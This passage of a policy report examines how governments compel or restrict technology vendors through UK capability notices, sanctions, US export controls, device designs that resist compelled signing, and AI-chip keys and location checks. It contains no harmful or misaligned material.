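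The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that Apple has five grounds of challenge and that the tribunal can hear two of them entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the UK. The Act supports the government's position because it allows a notice to require action abroad, but Apple could answer that this provision covers where a firm must act, not whose messages it must intercept. The question may matter even for British users if Apple keeps their data on foreign servers.

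The other public ground is whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The Act expressly allows obligations "relating to the security" of a service. That could include a duty to weaken security, or it could mean only a duty to protect the service, or the interception equipment, from intruders. If Apple wins on this ground, the government would lose much of its power to stop firms from introducing end-to-end encryption in services well beyond iCloud.

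Even then there may be no ruling. Martin points out that the tribunal has twice noted that the government could withdraw or settle a case rather than give up its secrecy, and Apple's first claim ended without a decision on its merits.

### Does the notice only preserve existing help?

After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. The spokesperson also said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

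The claim about maintaining help is true of customers who never turned on ADP, since Apple could always decrypt their backups. For customers who had turned it on, Apple had no such ability to maintain, and the first notice, as the press described it, required Apple to create one or remove the feature. The claim better describes the second notice. If that notice dates from September 2025, Apple had already stopped offering ADP to new British users, and the notice would mainly prevent it from bringing the feature back.

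So "maintain" is a fair word for the duty, but it still stops a firm from adding a protection that its customers elsewhere can have, even though the firm may have good security reasons to add it. The comparison with a search of a home fits the warrant better than the notice. The nearest equivalent to the notice would be a law requiring every locksmith to keep copies of customers' keys in case the police needed one.

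Privacy International argues that any secret notice that undermines end-to-end encryption creates weak points for hackers and encourages other governments to make similar demands. Leigh Day, the law firm acting for the campaign groups, says they are concerned about political dissidents and religious and LGBT+ communities, whom a state might single out for surveillance. Liberty (2026) lists bank details, health records and private conversations among the data at risk.

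Apple withdrew ADP openly, which left British customers with the same protection as people in other countries who never turned it on. The security objection would be stronger if Apple had secretly built a way into accounts that still appeared to have ADP, but as far as outsiders can tell, it did not. Customers who wanted the extra protection still lost something, because anyone who breaks into Apple's key store, or any government that can order Apple to use it, may now be able to reach data that ADP would have kept from them.

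Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes the groups' own case as disputing the lawfulness, necessity and secrecy of the whole legal regime, not only Apple's notice. The European court's ruling against forced decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* should help them. The government can distinguish that ruling by arguing that Telegram would have had to break a protection its users were relying on, whereas Apple could stop offering one. The court's reasoning about harm to uninvolved users applies to both situations, but less strongly when users know they have lost that protection.

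Secrecy is the weakest part of the government's position, and people with intelligence experience have criticised it too. In 2018 two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, wrote that the details of any scheme for access to encrypted data would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened. Andrew Dwyer of Royal Holloway, University of London, told Martin that a notice capable of removing encryption from millions of people does not deserve the same protection as a live operation. A suspect who learns of a wiretap can avoid it, but British iPhone users could see that ADP had gone without any government explanation.

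### Could a notice require a signed update?

The Apple dispute concerns decryption keys. Neither the Act's sections on notices nor the 2018 regulations mention software updates, signatures or signing keys, so any power to compel a signature would have to come from more general wording.

The closest provisions are in the third schedule to the regulations, which covers equipment interference. A notice may require a firm to maintain the capability for someone to interfere with equipment to obtain communications or other information, and to develop or modify any systems needed for this. Software that removes the passcode limits from a locked phone like Farook's, so that police can search it under a warrant, would interfere with the phone to obtain information. The phone would run that software only with the vendor's signature. The wording seems to cover a duty to keep such software ready and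 to sign a copy for each phone named in a warrant.

The rules on interception provide another way to compel a firm to sign software. The owner of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service could regain the ability to intercept messages by changing the app. If a notice required that ability, the firm would have to sign an update to provide it.

However, British courts are reluctant to read general words as allowing serious interference with basic rights. A court might expect Parliament to mention signing if it meant to let ministers use a firm's update system against its customers. The minister must also show that the notice is proportionate, which would be much easier for software tied to one suspect's phone than for a weakened version sent to everyone. The text gives reasonable support to the narrower kind of order. Apple's ground about regulating security may lead the tribunal to address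 the wider kind.

If the notice relied on equipment interference, the minister could not get an injunction under section 255 against a vendor outside the UK. The minister could seek one if the notice relied on interception, although a British injunction is of limited use against a company with no British staff or assets.

A notice may require a firm to be able to send the agency any specified type of data "required to secure equipment interference". A signing key is data, so this wording could cover it, but it more naturally refers to things like a device's identifier or technical settings. An older statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, also supports the narrow reading. It lets British authorities demand the keys to encrypted information but expressly exempts keys intended and used only for electronic signatures, and it would be odd if ministers could get round that exemption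 through a general phrase in regulations.

A key handover would also be hard to call proportionate if the firm could sign a single file instead. The argument for compelled signing is therefore much stronger than the argument for taking the key, but no public ruling has tested either.

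## Orders to withhold updates and services: sanctions and export controls

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), now required a licence to send Huawei or 68 of its affiliates any item covered by US export rules. Within days Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, although no court had ordered it to write, sign or hand over anything.

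### From a listing to a missing update

A withholding order starts when a government names a customer, such as Huawei, or describes a kind of customer or use. Every vendor under that government's law must then work out which of its dealings have become illegal. Vendors have reason to be cautious, because supplying a customer by mistake can bring a heavy fine, while a wrongful refusal usually risks only a contract dispute. The vendor then closes the customer's accounts, lets its licences lapse and stops sending it updates.

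How soon a customer notices the cutoff depends on how often its systems need something from the vendor. Email hosted on the vendor's servers can stop the same day. A program with an annual licence works until the renewal date. Firmware keeps running, and the customer may notice nothing until someone finds a flaw that the customer cannot patch.

Vendors can't always single out one customer's devices. If a vendor signs the same file for all devices of a model, a blocked customer can get that file from a reseller and install it. To prevent this, the vendor has to tie each signed copy to one device, as Apple does with iPhones, or make the software check with the vendor's servers before it runs.

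Some programs also need an activation code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) clarified the controls on certain "software keys" that let a customer use items such as software tools. A government can restrict these keys for the same purpose, though they are not signing keys, and a customer that already has the program may then be unable to use it.

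### What the government has to show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), which eased the restrictions on Huawei, describes how the government adds a company to the Entity List. That process is much easier for the government than the one it faced in the San Bernardino case.

| | Order to Apple, 2016 | Listing of Huawei, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A judge | A committee of officials from several departments, by majority vote |
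| What the government had to show | A warrant for one phone, and that helping would not unduly burden Apple | A reasonable belief that Huawei threatened US security or foreign policy interests |
| What the vendor had to do | Write and sign new software | Stop supplying Huawei, or get a licence |
| Whom it affected directly | The user of one phone, who was dead | Huawei, its affiliates and their customers |

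Most of Apple's arguments would not help a vendor in Google's position. The vendor cannot object to being made to create something, because it only has to stop supplying updates and services. It may lose a great deal of business, but the committee does not have to weigh that loss, whereas a judge would under the All Writs Act. The committee must vote unanimously to take a company off the list, so a single department can block its removal.

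Export rules are also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. It also exempts them from the main US statute for challenging agency decisions in court, much as Australia did with its notices. A vendor can still bring a constitutional claim or apply for a licence.

The penalties for breaking US export rules are far heavier than Lavabit's fine of $5,000 a day. Each wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a licence.

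A licence requirement also gives the government bargaining power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider certain AI chip exports to China case by case if the applicant certifies that it meets a list of conditions. A vendor that wants the sale might accept a condition that no court could impose on it, such as building in a new means of control, so the power to withhold a licence can have the same effect as a capability order.

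### Huawei and Google's part of Android

Anyone may use Android's open-source core, but phone makers need Google's permission to install its apps and services. US export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download, so Huawei could keep using the core. Huawei also signed the operating system for its own phones and could keep sending them updates. Fortune (2019) predicted that Google's security fixes would still reach Huawei through the open-source project, but more slowly than when Google sent them directly to manufacturers.

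Huawei lost the software that Google controlled, so its new models could not come with the Play Store, Gmail or Google Maps. Some owners installed the apps from other sources, and in February 2020 Google warned them against it. In its statement, reproduced in CnTechPost's *Google warns users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020), Google said the apps would not work reliably because it did not allow its services to run on "uncertified devices". Google certified each phone model, and the new Huawei models could not get certification. Google presented certification as a way to keep tampered software off phones, which it is, but it was also a way to enforce the US listing.

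Phones already on the market had more protection. Four days after the listing, the government issued a temporary licence that let firms send software updates to any Huawei handset available to the public by 16 May 2019. It also let them maintain existing networks and tell Huawei about security flaws. The licence initially lasted 90 days. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) extended it to 16 February 2020, and after further extensions it expired that August.

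The exemption shows that officials knew a complete cut-off would harm people who had merely bought a phone. But because its terms were short, Google could never promise them updates more than a few months ahead. Huawei also took advantage of the cut-off date by reissuing the P30 Pro, a model from before the listing, with Google's apps in 2020.

Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Losing Google's apps hurt sales in Europe, where customers expected them, but it cannot explain the whole drop, because phones sold in China already lacked those apps. In 2020 the US government also cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor.

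### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. According to WorldECR (2025), the main reason was that the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it. S&P Global puts Nayara's share of India's refining capacity at about 8%.

Microsoft then cut off the company's email, Teams messaging and other services. Rediff (2025) dates this to Monday 28 July. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara complained it could not access its own data despite having "fully paid-up licences". Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract by acting on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

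The court formally notified Microsoft of the case that same Monday. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The judge closed the case but allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

Nayara credited the court with getting its services restored. Microsoft gave no legal reason for restoring them, but it mentioned continuing discussions with the EU in a statement reported by The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. It may have decided that the sanctions did not require the cut-off, or that the EU would not punish it for restoring services. The court never ruled on either question, so the case does not establish that a customer can force a vendor to ignore foreign sanctions.

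The dispute shows how a vendor can face conflicting legal risks. EU sanctions law protects a firm that withholds resources from a sanctioned company in good faith, unless the firm was negligent. An Indian court does not have to honour that protection in a case about a contract with an Indian customer. A firm with no business in India would have had little reason to restore service.

Nayara's refinery kept running after the company lost its email. It did cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Reuters reported that Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for email.

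### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first person sanctioned was Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor. The order barred Americans and American companies from providing him with goods or services, but it did not sanction the court itself.

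The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. European politicians took this as proof that the US government could turn off a public institution's software. But Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

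Both versions are consistent with Khan losing his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether its own staff or the court's administrators disconnected him. That matters more for judging Microsoft's conduct than for judging the sanctions. A vendor can tell a customer to remove one user, and the customer may do so to protect everyone else's service.

A withholding order can fail in court when it restricts speech. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the sanctions against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with Khan and claimed a right to communicate with him. A company selling email accounts would find that argument harder to make.

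### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced AI chips have been able to rent them in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, US officials concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, narrows this gap in the controls.

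The rule is aimed at customers based in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. It also covers companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

| Who needs a licence | What they must refuse to do without one |
|---|---|
| Anyone exporting or passing on advanced AI chips | Send them to a data centre, in any country, that they know will provide a significant amount of computing power to such a customer |
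| A data centre that already has the chips | Start providing that much computing power to such a customer |
| A data centre that was already doing so before the rule | Continue beyond 90 days, or "face future export restrictions" |
| Anyone sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Send them at all, unless the recipient or its parent is based in the US and the sender meets reporting requirements |

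The first three rows do not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. Officials will consider applications for data centres case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's work across several buildings.

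The rule still regulates chips, not computing services as such. It applies to a foreign data centre by treating a change in how the centre uses its chips as a new transfer, which needs a licence even if the centre bought the chips lawfully. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. But the centre's operator may care more about its next order of chips than about winning that argument, and the warning about future export restrictions targets that concern. Nvidia has already passed the pressure on to its customers by telling them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

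These requirements cover software associated with the chips, so a vendor that knew of a forbidden use might have to stop sending some updates, though they do not require Nvidia to switch off a chip. Whether those updates include ordinary firmware would depend on how export law classifies each file.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The public can comment until January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

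### Where withholding fails

A data centre that ignores the rule can keep using the chips it has, unless those chips need something like a regularly renewed signed licence to run. The government can deny the centre new chips, but that threat is weaker if the centre can buy from smugglers or does not plan to expand.

Customers also find replacements, at very different speeds. Nayara replaced its email within days. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company, even though Microsoft says the court never lost service. Huawei took years to replace Android. It introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2019, and by 2024 had a version that no longer ran Android apps. Phones running that version don't need Google's permission, so the US government can't threaten to take it away.

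When a ban cuts off updates to equipment that customers cannot easily replace, they usually keep running old firmware. Its flaws endanger anyone who exchanges data with them. The flaws can also harm the interests of the government that imposed the ban, because a customer trying to remove a vendor's restrictions from a chip would rather have firmware with a known flaw than a patched version.

The vendor also loses influence over the device. If a government later wanted chips to report their location or limit what they run, the vendor would normally add those functions through a signed update, which a customer cut off from updates would not receive.

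## How firms refuse, redesign or cooperate

A firm ordered to sign software or hand over a key can fight the order in court, publicise it, withdraw the product, close down or comply. It can also redesign its products so that such an order would achieve nothing, but it usually has to do this before the order arrives.

| Response | Example | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigate | Apple in San Bernardino | Held off the order for six weeks, until the FBI found another way in | Legal fees, a public fight with the government and a threat to demand the signing key |
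| Publicise | Press reports of the first UK notice to Apple | US pressure, after which the UK reportedly limited its demand to British users | A firm that revealed the notice itself would have broken the secrecy rule |
| Withdraw a product | Apple's encrypted backups in the UK | Apple did not have to build a hidden way into accounts that still looked protected | British customers lost the protection |
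| Close | Lavabit | No new connections for the FBI to decrypt | The whole business |
| Redesign | Google's Pixel 2 phone | A signed update to the security chip cannot unlock a seized phone | Google cannot repair that chip's passcode software on a locked phone without destroying the data |
| Comply quietly | BlackBerry, if it gave Canadian police its global key | Years without a public dispute | Police could decrypt any consumer message they intercepted |

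Litigation suits a firm that can afford good lawyers from the first day. Lavabit's owner went to his first hearing without a lawyer, and the company lost its appeal largely because it raised its main argument too late. Shutting down is realistic only for an owner willing to lose the business, which rules out most large companies.

### A phone that refuses its maker's signature

Google's Pixel phones encrypt the owner's data, and a separate security chip releases the key only after checking the passcode. The chip's firmware also limits how fast anyone can guess. *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) describes how an attacker could replace that firmware with a malicious version, either by finding a flaw in the signature check or by getting the malicious version properly signed. Google thought the first was hard because the checking code is tiny and isolated. It worried more about the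 second because some employees must have access to the signing keys and could be coerced or tricked.

The Pixel 2's security chip will not accept new firmware for the passcode check, even if it is signed, until someone enters the correct passcode. Google can still force an update without the passcode, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the owner's data.

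The passcode limits show how much depends on this firmware. Android's rules for phones running version 14, released in 2023, require a wait of at least 30 seconds after the tenth wrong guess. From the fortieth, the minimum wait doubles with every ten further wrong guesses, up to a day. The first 150 guesses take about two weeks, and after that an attacker gets one guess a day. Trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would therefore take about 27 years, compared with the 13 minutes it would have taken with the software the FBI wanted for Farook's iPhone.

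According to *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019), a small program on the Pixel 2's security chip holds the secrets, and updating that program wipes them. To avoid this, the phone installs a new version beside the old one and moves the secrets across when the owner next uses them. Google changed the mechanism in the Pixel 3, whose Titan M chip has two firmware slots. A new version goes into the inactive slot and stays on "hold" until someone enters the right passcode. Anyone who resets the passcode without knowing it, as a repair shop might, has to wipe the secrets first.

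Other manufacturers don't have to copy this. The Android 9 rules, which Mayrhofer quotes, strongly recommended it for phones with a suitable chip and said it would probably become compulsory. The Android 14 rules still only recommended it.

A related rule is compulsory for Android phones that can reopen the owner's encrypted storage after restarting for an update, before the owner has entered the passcode, so that notifications keep arriving. These phones must protect the data from an attacker who has the phone, can send it an update and can sign with the key of "any vendor or company". The rule covers only attackers who cannot alter the tamper-resistant chip, read the running phone's memory or get the passcode. A police force with a seized phone and a court order against the vendor is in a similar position to this attacker.

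### Apple's version

Ash (2016) noted in *Friday Q&A 2016-02-19* that during the San Bernardino case, some people believed even Apple could not break into newer iPhones, which had a separate processor called the Secure Enclave. A separate processor does not keep the vendor out if the vendor can sign new software for it that removes the limits. Apple's current documentation describes several protections against changed software.

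The first is a secret number unique to each device. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that in iPhones with an A9 or later chip, the Secure Enclave generates this number itself during manufacturing and writes it permanently into the chip. Neither Apple nor its suppliers can read or store it, so Apple has no copy to hand over.

Apple ties the data to the software as well as to the device. When the phone starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it is loading and combines it with secrets in the chip to derive a key. That key unlocks another key, which is needed to reach the owner's data. If someone changes the software, the hash changes, so the hardware derives a different key and the data stays locked.

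A genuine update also changes the hash, so Apple needs a way to keep the data accessible. As Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* describes, the hardware works out which key the new version will produce. While the old version still has access, it encrypts the device's key again under that new key. A version forced onto a locked phone without the owner's authorisation should miss this step, so it might run normally but be unable to read anything the passcode protects.

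Devices released since autumn 2020 also count wrong guesses in a separate storage chip. The chip raises the count before it checks each guess, so cutting the power after a mistake should not give an attacker an uncounted guess. On an iPhone, the chip erases the protected data after ten failed attempts. The FBI had wanted to use new software to switch off the limit on guesses, but on these devices new software for the main processor could not simply do that.

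According to Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes*, phones with the A12 chip also block access to passcode-protected data when they start in recovery or firmware-update mode. The San Bernardino order had suggested loading the FBI's file in one of those modes. Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack* says iPhones running iOS 18 or later restart if they stay locked for a long time, which makes it harder for police to keep a seized phone in the state they found it in.

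Google's promise is clearer than Apple's. Google designed its rule to constrain its own staff, while Apple writes about "attackers" and claims only that its design helps prevent access after unauthorised changes. Both accounts come from the manufacturers, and no public court case has tested either design against an order to sign.

### Orders that these designs do not stop

These designs work best on a phone that was locked when the police seized it. If Google's rule works as described, handing over the key gives the police no more than compelled signing would. They could sign the chip's firmware themselves, but they would still need the owner's passcode to install it.

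A suspect who is still using the phone has much less protection. On the Pixel 3, the owner approves new firmware by entering the passcode, which people do many times a day without knowing what they are approving. A government could also make the vendor sign a modified operating system without changing the security chip. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) acknowledges that anyone who compromises the operating system can record the passcode and use it later, because the owner types it into ordinary software.

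Mayrhofer offers a partial remedy based on attestation. The phone can sign a statement containing a hash of its operating system, and anyone can compare that hash with the one for the version Google publishes. If Google had made a special version for one suspect, the hashes would differ. But somebody has to check, and the comparison would not expose a backdoor in the version everyone receives.

Requiring the owner to approve updates also does not protect an owner who agrees to the search, because anyone who gives the police the passcode makes the vendor's help unnecessary. Legal ownership is not enough to approve an update, however, because the phone checks only the passcode. San Bernardino County owned Farook's phone and consented to the search, but it could not have approved an update because it did not know his passcode.

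The protection also ends once data leaves the phone, unless the backup has a similar design. In Google's system, as Mayrhofer describes it, the phone encrypts the backup with a random key. It encrypts that key with the owner's PIN, and then again for a secure chip in Google's data centre. To restore the backup, the owner's new phone encrypts the PIN and sends it to that chip. The chip checks the PIN, counts wrong guesses and returns the key, newly encrypted so that only the phone can decrypt it. Google stores the backup but should not be able to read it. By default, Apple keeps keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so a government can ask for those instead of the phone.

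Letting owners refuse updates does not protect them from an order that the vendor withhold updates, because they cannot produce an update without the vendor. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that an iPhone must contact Apple's server for every update, and that the server signs only versions Apple currently allows. Apple uses this system to block outdated versions, but could also use it to refuse updates to a particular customer.

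A government can also regulate a redesign before the firm builds it. In the UK, ministers can now require advance notice of a redesign and freeze it during a review. To avoid a freeze, a firm may need to finish the work before the government starts looking into it, and even then it could receive a notice requiring it to restore access. The US has no general law of this kind.

### Crypto AG

A vendor that wants to help the state has no reason to use these defences. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments from the 1950s. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services, describes how the company's Swedish owner first agreed to let US intelligence use it. In 1970 US agencies and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly became its joint owners. The company exported machines with deliberately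 weak encryption, which the agencies could break with realistic effort.

Buyers had little chance of finding out that their machines had been weakened, even after an insider spoke up. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that the company was weakening machines meant for export, and named its owners. The police asked army communications specialists to examine a machine, but it took until 1982 to get a suitable one from a neighbouring country. A year later the specialists could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though they found that the circuits did not match the user manual.

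The next warning came from Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman whom Iran had held for nine months on suspicion of spying. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* reports that the BND allegedly paid $1 million for his release. It also cites the intelligence writer Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, who said the affair was one reason the BND left the partnership in 1993. Crypto AG dismissed Bühler that spring, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former staff and directors. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the police dropped the case in 1995.

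The Swiss foreign intelligence service had been obtaining reliable information about the company's owners and weak machines since autumn 1993, and had begun collecting technical details so that it too could break the encryption. It told neither the police nor its minister. It later operated with the Americans' consent. GPDel found this cooperation legal but thought it wrong that no defence minister had known about it until 2019. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that the company was liquidated in 2018.

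Crypto AG is an extreme case because intelligence agencies owned it from 1970. The earlier years are more relevant to an ordinary vendor because a private owner chose to cooperate. No government needed a court order in either period, so no judge considered the risk to customers. Most employees apparently knew only rumours, and Bühler's imprisonment shows that staff could be harmed by an arrangement they had not agreed to.

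Swiss authorities probably never received weak machines. GPDel attributes this partly to their ability to inspect the equipment they bought and even influence its design, which it considers possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. Foreign customers had to trust the company's account of its product.

### What transparency reports and canaries reveal

Many technology firms publish transparency reports that count the government demands they receive. These reports can show whether demands are rising, which countries make them and how often the firm hands over data. They are much less useful for judging the danger of any single order. The warrant for Lavabit's keys concerned one user and would have counted as one demand, although it exposed more than 400,000 users.

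Secrecy laws make firms' published counts of government demands even vaguer. US firms can report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so readers cannot tell whether a firm received none or hundreds. Australian firms can normally publish only totals, and a firm bound by a UK notice may have to leave it out of its count.

Some firms try to get round secrecy rules with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the firm has never received a certain kind of secret order. The firm removes the statement if one arrives. This assumes that a government can forbid a firm to speak but may find it harder to make the firm lie. In its transparency report for 2014, the discussion site Reddit wrote that it had never received a classified request for user information. The statement was missing from the next report, published in March 2016, and the chief executive said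 he had been advised not to comment.

Readers could reasonably suspect that Reddit had received an order, but they could not tell what it demanded or whom it affected. Once a firm has removed its canary, it cannot use it to signal a second order. Lawyers may also remove a canary out of caution. Some governments restrict canaries by law. Australia's 2015 data retention law makes it a crime to disclose that a warrant for a journalist's communications records does or does not exist, so a firm cannot safely publish a canary about such warrants.

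Neither method reliably detects voluntary help. A canary stating that a firm has received no court orders stays true if officials ask for help without an order and the firm agrees. Crypto AG could truthfully have said that no court had ever ordered it to weaken a machine.

### Can a state only make a firm use keys it holds?

Firms that give up their own access to customers' data often hope that a government cannot make them use a key they do not have. This can be true for a device already on sale. No order can make Apple hand over the secret keys inside existing iPhones if, as Apple says, it never had them.

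A firm that holds no decryption keys usually still has a signing key. The maker of an end-to-end encrypted app could use that key to sign an update that copies messages before encrypting them. So a customer also needs to know what the firm's signature can authorize on the device.

Being unable to comply may not be a legal excuse. Russia fined and blocked Telegram despite its claim that it could not comply, and a UK notice can stop a firm from getting rid of its keys. Australia's limit on capability notices comes closer to allowing this excuse, but it does not apply to voluntary requests.

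A vendor can help a government read customers' messages without handing over a key. Crypto AG's customers set their own keys, but intelligence agencies could still read their messages because the machines' encryption was weak.

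## The keys in AI chips and the laws that could reach them

Companies train and run large AI models mostly on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. Like a phone, such a GPU runs only firmware signed by its vendor. But it has no passcode known only to its owner, so it lacks the Pixel's defence against the phone's own maker. The data centre's operator chooses whether to install an update, and the chip checks only that Nvidia signed it.

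### Who holds which key

Nvidia keeps the key that signs the firmware of its H100 GPU, and a root of trust inside the chip checks the signature at startup.

Each H100 also has its own attestation key, which Nvidia puts into the chip during manufacture. Nvidia uses another key to sign a certificate showing that the attestation key belongs to a genuine GPU. Customers can check the chip's attestation reports themselves or send them to a verification service that Nvidia runs. Either way, they rely on Nvidia for the list of approved firmware hashes and for notice of revoked certificates.

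| Key or service | Who holds it | What its holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Nvidia | Sign firmware that slows or halts any GPU of that model, or copies its data, if someone installs it |
| Attestation key | The individual GPU | Impersonate that one GPU, for example to fake its location |
| Certificate key | Nvidia | Make a fake GPU look genuine |
| Verification service and its lists | Nvidia | Make a genuine GPU fail its check, or pass altered firmware as genuine |

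Only the firmware-signing key would let a government halt a chip. If Nvidia revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU would keep working. A bank that rents GPUs and checks their attestation reports might stop using it, but an operator that trains its own models on its own chips has no need to check those reports.

Nvidia has limited its own products with signed firmware before, and its experience shows that one mistaken release by the vendor can defeat such a limit. In February 2021 it halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit. The next month it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and miners passed copies around.

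### How a chip could prove where it is

US lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips rather than halting them. In S&P Global's 2025 podcast *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling*, Democratic Representative Bill Foster discussed a plan to confirm chips' locations using cryptographic challenges and technology already in the chips.

In such a check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with a message that only its attestation key could produce, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to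 reply.

A slow answer proves little, since a busy network can make a nearby chip look distant. The chip also needs time to compute its answer, and every millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a former engineer, as saying the method can identify which country a chip is in, which is enough for export controls.

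A smuggler can't make a signal travel faster, but could extract the chip's attestation key and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the servers' memory modules with equipment that cost less than $1,000. That method would not expose a key that stays inside a GPU, and a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip.

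### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, reports where GPUs are. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Until then it had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will now require it for "neocloud" providers outside the US, which are companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

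The 100,000 GPUs are a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The software also works best with honest customers, because a smuggler can leave it off. If a provider should be reporting 5,000 GPUs and reports only 3,000, the shortfall is a reason to question the provider, but the software can't show whether the missing 2,000 are in China. Nvidia also sends people to customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

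Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling, but adds that no company can stop it alone.

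### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make such checks a legal duty. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). The latest public text is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

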